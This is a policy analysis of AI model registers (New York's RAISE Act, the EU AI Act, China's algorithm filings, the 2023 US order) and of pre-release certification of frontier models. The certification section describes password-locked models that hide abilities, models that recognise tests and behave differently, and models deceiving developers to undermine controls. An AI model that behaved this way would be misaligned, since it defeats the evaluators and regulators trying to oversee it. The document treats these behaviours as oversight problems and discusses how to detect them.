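McKernon and colleagues would run the register inside government, with little outsourcing, partly so that officials gain technical experience. Only approved officials could read the full entries. Officials might use these to find models covered by a new law, or to share information with other governments in an emergency. Guha and colleagues add that a register could give models reliable names, so that when several people report accidents, an agency can tell whether they mean the same model. They also warn that if several agencies kept separate registers, no one would see the overall pattern. A single register would also be difficult, since no American agency has authority over all uses of AI.

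The twice-yearly review is a compromise between quarterly and annual reporting. The US Department of Commerce proposed quarterly reports for frontier models in September 2024, but McKernon and colleagues thought these would put constant pressure on developers and reveal little more about safety, while an entry left for a year or more would go out of date. Old models need regular review too, because a developer might relax the security around a model years after its release without creating anything that needs a new entry. Confirming an entry is worth little if an employee simply approves the previous text, and an official who suspects this has to go back to checking the entry.

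### Fines and the duty on customers

McKernon and colleagues prefer fines based on turnover to a fixed sum because some developers are small academic teams and others are among the richest companies in the world. EU data protection law already allows fines of up to 4 percent of global turnover for the most serious breaches. A fine based on turnover does little to deter a well-funded company that has no sales yet, but McKernon and colleagues also allow for a fixed daily fine, which could deter such a company.

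Hadfield and colleagues propose removal from the register as the minimum penalty for false or inadequate filings. Since nobody could lawfully use an unregistered model, removal would take the model off the market. It would also disrupt every business that relied on the model, so officials might hesitate to do it over one wrong figure. The power to remove models makes the register more like a licence, because an official can end the right to sell.

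Fines still require the government to find the offender, so McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on a second method, a duty on other businesses to use only registered models. They compare it with rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities and American employers to check that staff may work in the country. The government would give each model an identifier and run a public website showing whether it is registered. Businesses that failed to check would face fines that rise with the size of the business and the scale of use. The duty might begin 6 to 12 months after the register opens, to give people time to learn about it.

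Suppose a phone manufacturer wants to build Heron into its handsets. It looks Heron up on the website, and its lawyers insist on a contract in which Aldermoor guarantees that the model is registered. If Aldermoor has not registered Heron, it loses the sale, even if no official has noticed the omission. Customers, who already know which models they are buying, therefore do part of the enforcement.

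The phone manufacturer could see from the website that Heron has an entry, but not whether the entry is true. The duty would therefore do almost nothing to catch false entries, though it is useful against missing ones. Customers may not even know whether a model needs an entry, because that usually depends on its training compute. Aldermoor could say that Heron falls below the threshold, and the manufacturer would have to take its word. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee either that a model is registered or that it does not need to be. A false guarantee would give the customer grounds to sue, but the customer would first have to discover that it was false.

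The method does not work when a model has no customers. If a developer kept its best model for its own research, nobody outside the company would ask to see a registration. Under the 2024 design, the company would not be breaking the law, because developers must file only once the public has access to a model.

A register only partly works for models whose weights anyone can download for free. A large firm that runs a downloaded model still has a duty to check it, and has reason to comply. But there is no sale to lose and often no contract, and people can copy, modify and rename the file until its origin is unclear. McKernon and colleagues concede that prosecuting individual members of the public would waste government resources.

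A regulator may also be unable to fine a company in another country that offers an unregistered model over the internet. It can still fine the phone makers, search engines and software firms in its jurisdiction that build the model into their products. Those fines could keep the model out of mainstream products, but anyone, including the people a government most worries about, could still use it through the host's website.

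### Whether filings can be trusted

American clinical trials are an example of a filing requirement that the government does not enforce. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the law requires sponsors of certain trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and to report the results there within 12 months of the trial's main completion date.

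Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 percent of a sample of trials broke the reporting rules. The study, an investigation by the journalist Charles Piller published in Science in January 2020, puts the figure at more than 55 percent of the 4,768 trials checked. Of 184 organisations with at least five trials due, 30 had never met a deadline. The FDA could fine sponsors up to $12,103 a day but had not demanded any fines. A monitoring project at the University of Oxford estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $6 billion. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the research, had not withheld any grants over the missing results. An FDA official told an industry conference that the agency had limited resources and encouraged voluntary compliance.

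DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, the researchers behind the Oxford project, reached a similar result in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (The Lancet, 2020). They found that compliance was poor and not improving, and thought lack of enforcement was the likely cause. More than a third of the trials had reported no results, according to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*.

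These breaches were late or missing results, so they are evidence about whether organisations file, not whether they file truthfully. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) gives more direct evidence on accuracy. It compared register entries with journal articles for late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and early 2017, and found at least one discrepancy in 74 percent. Many entries therefore needed checking, but a discrepancy may be minor, and the error may be in the article.

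Some sponsors did much better. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials supporting the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before the 2007 reporting law applied, 64 percent were registered and 10 percent had results on the website. Both figures were 100 percent for trials covered by the law, but there were only 41 of them. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the law caused the change. Still, these sponsors were seeking FDA approval, and people probably file more carefully with an agency whose approval they need.

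A simple register does not require AI developers to get approval, but a developer will need an entry if customers refuse to buy without one. This gives the developer a reason to register, but much less reason to send accurate updates later. A legislature could strengthen the incentive to update by making a registration lapse when the developer misses a twice-yearly review, so that customers would notice.

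Publicity also helped with clinical trials. According to Science, a 2015 news report that named offenders led to immediate improvement, and universities such as Johns Hopkins later added staff to keep up with their filings. Journalists and academics could identify offenders because the register was public. In McKernon and colleagues' register, only the fact of registration would be public, so outsiders could not tell whether entries were out of date or incomplete. Publishing the date of each entry's last review would reveal some failures without exposing trade secrets.

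The evidence from hedge funds is more encouraging. Guha and colleagues report that hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements were introduced, citing research in the Journal of Accounting Research by Colleen Honigsberg, one of their co-authors. They suggest that registration might similarly lead AI developers to improve their internal compliance and testing. They do not say how much misreporting fell, and how well the result applies to AI depends on what else came with registration. If hedge funds became more careful because they expected inspections, a register without inspectors would not have the same effect.

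### Objections to registers

One worry is that officials will receive more entries than they can review. Guha and colleagues noted in October 2023 that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than 120,000, and that even a small share of these could overwhelm a regulator. Officials would then miss both errors and the most important entries. Supporters propose setting the threshold high and grouping models into families. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that only 24 models above 10^26 FLOP would be released by the end of 2026, which a modest office could handle. But the threshold for dangerous fields is a thousand times lower and could bring in many specialised scientific models.

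A register can grow very large even when the legal duty is narrow. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, but the reporting law did not apply to most of them. An agency with such a register must first work out which entries fall within its enforcement powers.

Guha and colleagues also fear that registration could reduce what the public knows about large models, because much of that knowledge comes from academics and from programmers who share their work openly, and a burdensome form could slow them down. Under the 2024 design, few academics train anything large enough to qualify, and those who do must mostly report what they already know. A student who downloads a registered model and fine-tunes it is a harder case. The resulting model has been trained with more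 than 10^26 FLOP, almost all of it used by the original developer. A law that counted all of that compute would put the student under the same duty as the developer, so legislators who want to protect open research should count only the compute that the student added.

Companies object that a government database could leak their trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues take this seriously, citing the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management by hackers based in China, discovered in 2015. Their main protection is to collect less information, so that a thief who copied the whole register would find no weights, no training data and no design detailed enough to reproduce a model. The thief might still find test results showing which models can help with dangerous tasks, and descriptions of how each company guards its weights. Those fields are also the most useful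 to officials, so leaving them out would defeat much of the register's purpose.

The most damaging objection is that nobody will act on the information. Guha and colleagues argue that registration is easiest to justify when it informs a particular government decision, and they doubt that it suits every harm people have proposed it for. Officials worried about biological weapons, for example, might achieve more by controlling the materials needed to make them. Supporters reply that the register would help the government enforce existing laws, such as export controls, and prepare it to write better ones. Hadfield and colleagues describe the register as a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need.

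Much of that benefit depends on laws that legislators may never pass. In the meantime, an official who reads that a model is dangerous can phone the developer, warn other agencies or look for a breach of existing law, but cannot use the register to delay the release. McKernon and colleagues sensibly suggest leaving out any field that lacks a clear link to one of the register's purposes. An emergency contact is easy to justify, but a description of security measures is harder to justify until an official has the power to require better ones.

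## Registers now in force and what they collect

The registers governments have set up collect much less about individual models than the 2024 design would. New York is about to start a list of frontier model developers. The European Union requires registration of AI systems used in certain fields and separate notification of the largest general-purpose models. China has collected filings on algorithms since 2022. The United States required reports on very large models for a little over a year, until President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

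### New York's list of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, then negotiated changes with legislators and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to an alert by the law firm Wiley that Mondaq (2026) reprinted.

The registration duty is in section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, which the State Senate publishes as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has filed a current "disclosure statement" and paid its share of the regulator's costs. In the revenue test for large developers, the state counts the whole corporate group's revenue in the previous calendar year. A company based elsewhere must also register if its model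 operates in the state. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt when they do academic research.

Suppose Aldermoor is privately owned, its group had revenue of $600 million last year, and Heron took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Its statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York
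- everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company, and everyone who did in the past five years
- three people whom officials can contact.

The statute does not require the statement to name Heron or give the model's size, training compute or test results. An official who reads it will learn who owns Aldermoor and whom to phone, but not how many frontier models the company has. Even the ownership field can be nearly empty, because a company listed on a stock exchange must name only holders of at least 50 percent and may have none.

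The state could ask for more information without passing another law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to contain whatever information the responsible office requires, and lets that office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use these powers to add a field for each model's name and training compute.

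Aldermoor must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. This is much less often than the twice-yearly review in the 2024 design, but names and addresses go out of date more slowly than facts about models. New York's duty also starts earlier, because it covers development as well as release. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has begun a training run it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. It is less clear whether Heron is already a "frontier model" during that run, because the law defines one as a model that "was trained" with more than that amount.

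New York's law creates a register rather than a licence, because officials cannot reject a complete statement on the grounds that they think the developer or its models are dangerous. Like a licensing law, it prohibits operating without a statement.

New York must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list must omit contact details, but the law is unclear on whether it should include addresses and owners. Customers are not required to consult the list, so the state has not adopted the enforcement method that McKernon and colleagues mainly relied on.

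A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for any company large enough to be covered. A fine of 4 percent of revenue, the EU data protection maximum that McKernon and colleagues cite, would be at least $20 million for the same company. If a large developer fails to transmit a document that the Act requires, which arguably includes a disclosure statement, the attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A guide to the Act in National Law Review (2026) treats the two penalties as distinct. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers (2026).

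The penalty clause also contains a drafting error. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a statement, but the Act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A developer's lawyers might try to use the error, but a court would probably interpret the clause according to its evident purpose.

The state opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, but neither outlet names a company that has registered. The list will probably be short, because several of the models that Kumar and Manning expected to exceed 10^26 FLOP may belong to the same developer, and some developers will not meet the revenue test or will have no connection with New York.

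### Reports on internal use and on accidents

New York requires more revealing information in a separate filing. Every three months, unless it agrees another reasonable schedule with the state, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of *catastrophic risk* from using its models inside the company. National Law Review reports that current state guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

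Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something equivalent to a serious crime, or evading the control of its developer or user.

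These summaries fill a gap in the 2024 design, which never required a company to file anything if it kept its best model for its own research. In New York, Aldermoor has to report on Heron even if no customer ever uses it. But it only has to summarise "any assessment", and the Act does not specify how often Aldermoor must make one or which tests it must run. Aldermoor sets those terms in its *frontier AI framework*, a safety document that every large developer must write, publish and follow. The framework has to describe how the company assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the systems that oversee it. A company that commits to frequent, thorough assessments in its framework will therefore send officials much more than one that commits to little.

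Only authorised staff may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's freedom of information law. Officials may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange such confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

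Any frontier developer, large or small, will also have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of establishing, or reasonably believing, that one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This does not replace the report to the state (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). Members of the public can file reports too.

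Some serious events fall outside the definition. Aldermoor would have to report a theft of Heron's weights as unauthorised access only if the theft resulted in death or bodily injury, and a loss of control over the model counts only on the same condition. The definition does include one kind of event that need not hurt anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Smaller developers also risk little by not reporting, because the attorney general's penalties under the Act apply only to large developers.

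### The officials who will read New York's filings

The filings go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, became deputy director for the RAISE Act in September 2026. Department staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already preparing for the law, and the state planned to hire more in the following weeks and months.

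The large developers will pay for this work, including its indirect costs, in shares that the department sets. DIGIT's funding will therefore grow with its expenses, which should help it avoid the shortage of resources that an FDA official blamed for weak enforcement of clinical trial reporting. But because so few companies will share the bill, each will notice an increase and may lobby against it.

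DIGIT can impose the daily penalty itself but relies on the attorney general to sue for the larger ones. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, which was still hiring, according to EconoTimes. Her office has encouraged employees of AI companies to report wrongdoing, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes. The Act bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and in good faith. Her office may need tips from employees to enforce this, because the Act gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a company or test its models. A similar law in Illinois requires independent audits.

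A third body, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, will do some testing. It has $55 million in donations and capital and will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, The Paypers reports. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from a state-backed consortium. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says the plan may be weak because the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre could test a released version of Heron through the chatbot, but not a stronger model that Aldermoor keeps for its own staff. DIGIT would have only Aldermoor's summary of that model.

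### Two filing duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets different filing duties for systems used in sensitive fields and for large general-purpose models. Suppose a recruitment firm uses Heron, Aldermoor's general-purpose model, to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm must register the tool in an EU database of high-risk systems under Article 49. Aldermoor does not register Heron there, because Heron has no particular field of use, but it must notify the European Commission under Article 52 if the model passes the EU's compute threshold.

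In 2024, the research organisation Convergence Analysis compared model registers in China, the EU and the United States. It found that entries in the EU's planned database would mainly contain basic information, such as contact details for the people responsible for a system. It expected the database to serve as a contact directory alongside the AI Act's much more extensive duties for high-risk systems. Article 71 of the Act makes most of the database public, but entries on uses such as law enforcement go into a restricted section.

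The usefulness of a directory like this depends on the Act's other duties. An official who finds the recruitment tool in the database can ask the firm for the documents those duties require it to keep. Under the 2026 Omnibus, the duties will not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027, so the database is unlikely to be of much practical use before then.

The delay does not affect the notification duty for general-purpose models. Each notification covers one model and must show that it meets the compute test, so the EU collects information that New York does not. A notification can arrive before training ends, because the two-week deadline starts running as soon as the provider knows that the model will pass the threshold.

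Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list resembles the public website that McKernon and colleagues proposed, though European businesses have no duty to check it before they use a model. A complete list would probably contain dozens of models, judging by Kumar and Manning's forecasts. Outsiders who estimate training compute could use the list to point out models that seem to be missing, which they cannot do while the Commission keeps notifications private.

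A large company that fails to register a high-risk system or give notice of a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These maximum fines are far higher than New York's daily penalty.

### China's algorithm filings

China's register was the earliest of the four, and in 2024 Convergence Analysis considered it the most comprehensive. It grew out of rules announced in 2021 for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in apps such as TikTok. Regulators later extended it to algorithms that synthesise text, images, sound or video, and then to generative AI services.

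A provider must file if its algorithm has "public opinion properties or [...] social mobilization capabilities", meaning that it could influence the public. The amount of compute used to train the algorithm is irrelevant. A small program that selects news for millions of readers can therefore need a filing, while a much larger model used to study proteins may not. Convergence Analysis concluded that the register's main purpose was to align algorithms with the political and social aims of the Chinese Communist Party.

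The filing includes the provider's name, the algorithm's field of use, and a self-assessment report. Some of this is public and some is for officials only. The original rules require the filing within 10 days after the service becomes available, so officials cannot count on reading it before release. The 2024 design and New York's law both require an earlier filing.

China's filing is more demanding than New York's disclosure statement because it includes a self-assessment, which officials can question the provider about. The self-assessment is much less useful as evidence on frontier risks. The filing system was designed to track influence over public opinion, so there is no particular reason for it to cover whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Supporters of a frontier register can cite China as proof that a large country can operate a filing system for algorithms, but not as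 evidence that such a system finds dangerous models.

### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer than any of these schemes to what the researchers proposed. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster, running at full speed, would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, but officials could use the cluster threshold to identify, before training began, a company that was able to train a covered model.

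Convergence Analysis lists three kinds of information that companies had to report to the federal government on an ongoing basis: their current and planned training, with the physical and digital security around it; who owned and held their models' weights, and how the companies protected them; and how the models performed in red-team tests. Officials could in principle have used these reports to compare companies' security measures and follow a model from the planning stage onwards.

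The duty ended before it could cover many models. In 2024 Convergence Analysis noted that the threshold was higher than the training compute of any existing model. By Kumar and Manning's count, only two publicly available models had exceeded it three months after the revocation, so the government could have received test results for at most two released models. It may have received more information about training plans and clusters. The Department of Commerce proposed quarterly reports only four months before the revocation.

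The episode is weak evidence about whether such reports are useful, because there were so few of them. It is better evidence of how a register's legal form affects how easily it can be ended. The 2023 order created something close to the register that Hadfield and colleagues had hoped to start without new legislation, but because it was created that way, the next president could end it without a vote in Congress. Ending registration in New York would require the state legislature to repeal the RAISE Act or Congress to override it.

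### Fields that are missing and entries nobody has used

Convergence Analysis expected AI registers to adopt many features of drug regulation, including safety testing by unbiased third parties before release. Under New York's law, developers disclose some information about tests, but most of it appears on their own websites. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The table compares the fields in the 2024 design with what New York will require from a large developer, and adds two items that New York collects but the design did not include.

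| Information | New York's requirement from January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Company name and contacts | Filed with DIGIT, which publishes the name |
| Owners | Filed with DIGIT |
| Release date, intended uses and restrictions | Published on the developer's website |
| Results of risk assessments | Summary on the developer's website |
| Protection of the weights | Described in the published framework, for unreleased models |
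| Response to accidents | Described in the published framework |
| Risk from use inside the company | Confidential summary sent to DIGIT |
| Parameters, training tokens and exact compute | None |
| Types of training data, architecture and hardware | None |

Publishing this information lets journalists, academics and rival companies look for errors and omissions, which they could not do under the 2024 design because only officials could read an entry. Similar publicity improved the reporting of clinical trials. Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify what they remove as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

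The missing parameter, token and hardware figures matter more, because without them DIGIT cannot do the simple arithmetic that would reveal a careless or false compute figure. It would also struggle to identify a company that claims to fall below 10^26 FLOP, since such a company files nothing. Without model names, DIGIT may be unable to tell whether several incident reports concern the same model. An incident report must include only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. DIGIT could easily solve this by giving each model an identifier and asking for it on both forms.

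There is also hardly any evidence yet that a regulator has acted on an entry. New York's duties have not begun, the EU has postponed the rules that would make its database useful, and the American reports stopped after about 15 months. Convergence Analysis describes several ways governments could use a register, such as requiring safety assessments or disabling risky models, but gives no example of an official in any of the three jurisdictions using a filing in these ways. New York may provide the first detailed account. From January 2028, DIGIT must report annually to the governor and legislature on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymous and aggregated form, and recommend any changes to the law. The Act does not require the report to cover how many developers registered, how many filings DIGIT checked or what it did about false ones.

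## How certification before release works

Certification lets officials hold up a model's release, which they can seldom do when they find something alarming in a register entry. It also makes the developer produce evidence about the model before selling it. Officials must then judge that evidence, which is much harder than checking that a form is complete.

Four works from 2023 and 2024 examine how a government could certify frontier models before release. Anderljung and colleagues discuss when licences are justified and at what stage to require them. *Certified Safe* sets out a detailed procedure based on aircraft certification. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, looks for lessons in the FDA's work. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a book on the FDA, and Carson Ezell weigh the idea's plausibility against its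 pitfalls. *Certified Safe* tries to answer several of their points.

### The application and the requirements

Under the procedure in *Certified Safe*, Aldermoor's first filing states only how much compute it plans to use to train Heron. If the figure is above 10^26 FLOP, Aldermoor must apply for permission to train. Officials can also ask for an application when a model is somewhat smaller, for instance because its design is new. A board of officials and independent machine-learning experts examines the application and later decides whether the model can be released.

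The application includes forecasts of how capable Heron will be at several points during training. Developers routinely save intermediate copies of a model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. Suppose Aldermoor predicts that the halfway checkpoint will answer 30 to 40 percent of a set of hard virology questions, and it answers 60 percent. Aldermoor must then revise its later forecasts and, if they now point to a much more capable model, tighten its security. In an extreme case the board can pause training. Aldermoor therefore risks a pause if it forecasts too low, but it will pay for security that Heron does not need if it forecasts too high. Repeated wrong forecasts also suggest that the developer does not understand the model it is building.

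Officials write the requirements for release while Heron is still training, which saves time. In aviation, such requirements are specific. A twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface, and its emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds "special conditions" for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32.

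*Certified Safe* recommends that the requirements for an AI model be specific and possible to demonstrate, and that together they cover every serious danger. These aims conflict. Officials can easily check that Heron gives biased answers to fewer than a set share of questions on a standard test, but the test covers only one kind of harm. A requirement that Heron never help anyone cause a catastrophe would cover far more, but no experiment could prove that Heron meets it. *Certified Safe* suggests starting with broad principles, which leave much to the board's judgement, and replacing them with precise rules as officials gain experience.

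### The evidence

Many of Aldermoor's experiments are capability tests, which should measure the worst that Heron can do rather than its typical behaviour. If customers will be able to fine-tune Heron, the testers must fine-tune it too. A weak attempt to draw out a dangerous ability could make a dangerous model look safe. Anderljung and colleagues would also bring in outside experts, who need enough skill, time and access to the model, since a shallow examination gives false assurance. They also want developers to test how reliably a model does what its developer and users intend, which they call controllability, though they expect this to be harder to measure than dangerous capabilities.

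Test results rarely prove a broad claim on their own, so the applicant also needs an argument connecting them. *Certified Safe* suggests a method from industries such as railways and aviation, in which engineers draw the argument as a tree. The main claim stands at the top, smaller claims that together support it come below, and each branch ends in evidence. Aldermoor's main claim might be that nobody will use Heron to make a nerve agent. It could rest on three smaller ones:

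- the chatbot refuses such requests even when users try hard to trick it
- customers cannot remove the refusals by fine-tuning
- thieves cannot take the weights.

Some researchers propose giving each claim a probability and combining them. If the board is 95 percent confident in each of Aldermoor's three claims, and the claims are independent, its confidence that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. Small doubts add up quickly, but the inputs are guesses, and the calculation ignores any danger that Aldermoor left out of the tree.

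The third claim depends on a security review. Officials would inspect the sites where the model is trained and stored, or approve a data centre in advance for models whose value to thieves does not exceed a certain level.

Applicants may also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. It gave regulators false explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them the truth. An AI developer could similarly submit one model for testing and release another. Researchers have shown that a developer could also "password-lock" a model so that it imitates a weaker one unless the user enters a password.

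The main safeguard in *Certified Safe* is for officials to repeat a sample of the experiments, without telling the applicant which ones. Suppose Aldermoor reports 40 experiments and has falsified two. If officials repeat 10 at random, and repeating a falsified experiment always exposes it, they have a 44 percent chance of catching at least one. Repeating 20 raises the chance to 76 percent. Officials would also have full access to the model, including its weights, and could run tests that Aldermoor has never seen. These checks work only if officials can confirm that the model they are testing is the one Aldermoor trained and plans to release. *Certified Safe* describes this problem as far from solved.

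### The decision and what follows it

The board needs a criterion for turning evidence into a decision, and Anderljung and colleagues propose four outcomes. A model that almost certainly poses no severe risk needs no special restrictions. If testers find no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, the developer can release the model with closer monitoring and limits on who receives the weights, perhaps for 12 months. If some uses are dangerous and others safe, release depends on safeguards, such as checking customers' identities, restricting fine-tuning or banning certain applications. If the risk is severe and nobody can reduce it with enough confidence, the developer must not release the model and should consider deleting it.

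Officials judge a model's risk by comparison with what people can already do. If instructions for making a weapon are easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger. This criterion is sensible, but to apply it officials need to test the model and also know how far someone would get without it.

If the board is not satisfied that Heron meets a requirement, Aldermoor can provide more evidence, change the model or ask for a narrower release. Changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests, so a narrower release might be quicker. A version of Heron that customers cannot fine-tune, for example, would not need to pass the tests on fine-tuning.

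The conditions of release can include emergency shutdown procedures, outside monitoring and security rules for the data centres that run the model. Aldermoor must also keep testing Heron, in case people find ways to give it new abilities. Aldermoor reports accidents and near misses to a central database, and inspectors visit to check that the safeguards are still in use. The board can fine Aldermoor, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

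The FDA supervises approved products in a similar way. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, cited in *Certified Safe*, the agency can inspect a drug company's data and systems at will and reviews new safety and efficacy data on approved drugs every 6 to 12 months. *Certified Safe* argues that AI certificates do not need regular renewal because newer models replace old ones so quickly. Skipping renewal seems less safe for a model that businesses build into their products and keep using for years.

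### Before training, internal use or public release

Regulators can learn most from certification before public release, because testers can then examine the finished model in the form that customers will use. But Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why certification at this stage may be inadequate. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers often use it internally or give it to paid testers first. A developer may never intend to release the model, and may instead use it to make inventions to sell.

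They therefore suggest a licence for development as well as one for release. To get the development licence, a developer might have to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before starting a training run. Other fields have similar requirements. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register, undergo a security assessment and accept inspections.

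At a gate before training, the board can't test the model because it doesn't exist yet. The board can examine Aldermoor's security and forecasts, but would have little basis for refusing permission because of what Heron might do. The gate is best suited to preventing theft. *Certified Safe* accepts that a first version of the system might leave this gate out and add it once models become more attractive to thieves.

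If approval is required before internal use, officials can test the trained model before the company's own engineers rely on it. *Certified Safe* treats internal use as a form of deployment that needs approval, with lighter requirements on matters such as bias if only trusted employees have access. It is hard to say where testing ends and use begins. If an Aldermoor engineer asks Heron to find faults in its own code, the company could call this either testing or use. Covert internal use is also hard to detect, because no customer sees the model. *Certified Safe* relies largely on employees to report it and recommends legal protection for those who do.

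New York's law does not require such approval, but its reports on internal risk cover the same period in a model's life. A government that doubts its ability to police internal use could begin with reports and require approval only for public release. But it would then have no power to stop a dangerous internal use that it learned about from a report.

### Error rates in an invented example

Every certification test will sometimes pass a dangerous model and stop a safe one. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, of which 2 are dangerous, and the test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 10 percent of the safe ones. On average, it stops 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones a year, and passes 0.4 dangerous ones, or two every five years. These figures and those in the table are invented. The table compares this test with a weaker one and with a version that has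 a stricter pass mark.

| Test | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly stops 10% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Weaker test: catches 50%, wrongly stops 20% | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Stricter pass mark: catches 95%, wrongly stops 30% | 1.9 | 5.4 | 0.1 |

With the first test, nearly half of the models that officials stop are dangerous. With the weaker test the share falls to 22 percent, so most developers who complain that their models were stopped unfairly would be right. Under the weaker test, half of the dangerous models would also go on sale with a government certificate, which might make customers less careful with them.

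A stricter pass mark does not solve the problem. Compared with the first test, it stops an extra 0.3 dangerous models a year and an extra 3.6 safe ones, or 12 more safe models for each additional dangerous one. That could still be worthwhile if a dangerous release might kill thousands of people and a wrongly stopped developer loses only a few weeks gathering more evidence. It is harder to justify if the danger is modest or the delay is long.

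The results also depend on how common dangerous models are. If only one appears every five years, the first test stops about 12 safe models for each dangerous one, even though the test is no worse. Most refusals may therefore be mistakes early in a certification scheme, when few models are dangerous.

A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first's. Two such tests that each catch 80 percent of dangerous models would together miss only 4 percent, though they would also stop 19 percent of safe models. But tests of AI models often share weaknesses. For example, some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, and such a model could pass both.

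Nobody knows the tests' error rates on real frontier models. In a 2024 paper cited in *Certified Safe*, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found serious flaws in common ways of evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Models also improve so quickly that standard tests become too easy within a few years. To measure how many dangerous models a test misses, officials would need models they already know are dangerous. They could use password-locked models, in which researchers have deliberately hidden an ability, and see whether testers find it. A regulator could run such trials before relying on a test to decide what may go on sale. But a test that finds deliberately hidden abilities may still miss ones that nobody suspected.

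### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A drug company first studies dosing and toxicity, then runs several phases of trials, which can involve thousands of patients. It submits the results to the FDA, whose experts usually take 6 to 10 months to decide. The most useful feature of this system for AI is that it makes firms produce evidence they otherwise would not. A developer that doesn't need approval may have little to gain from testing its model for dangerous abilities, since the results could only be bad news. If approval were required, the developer could not sell the model until it had done those tests, and finding a better way to prove safety would get its product to market sooner.

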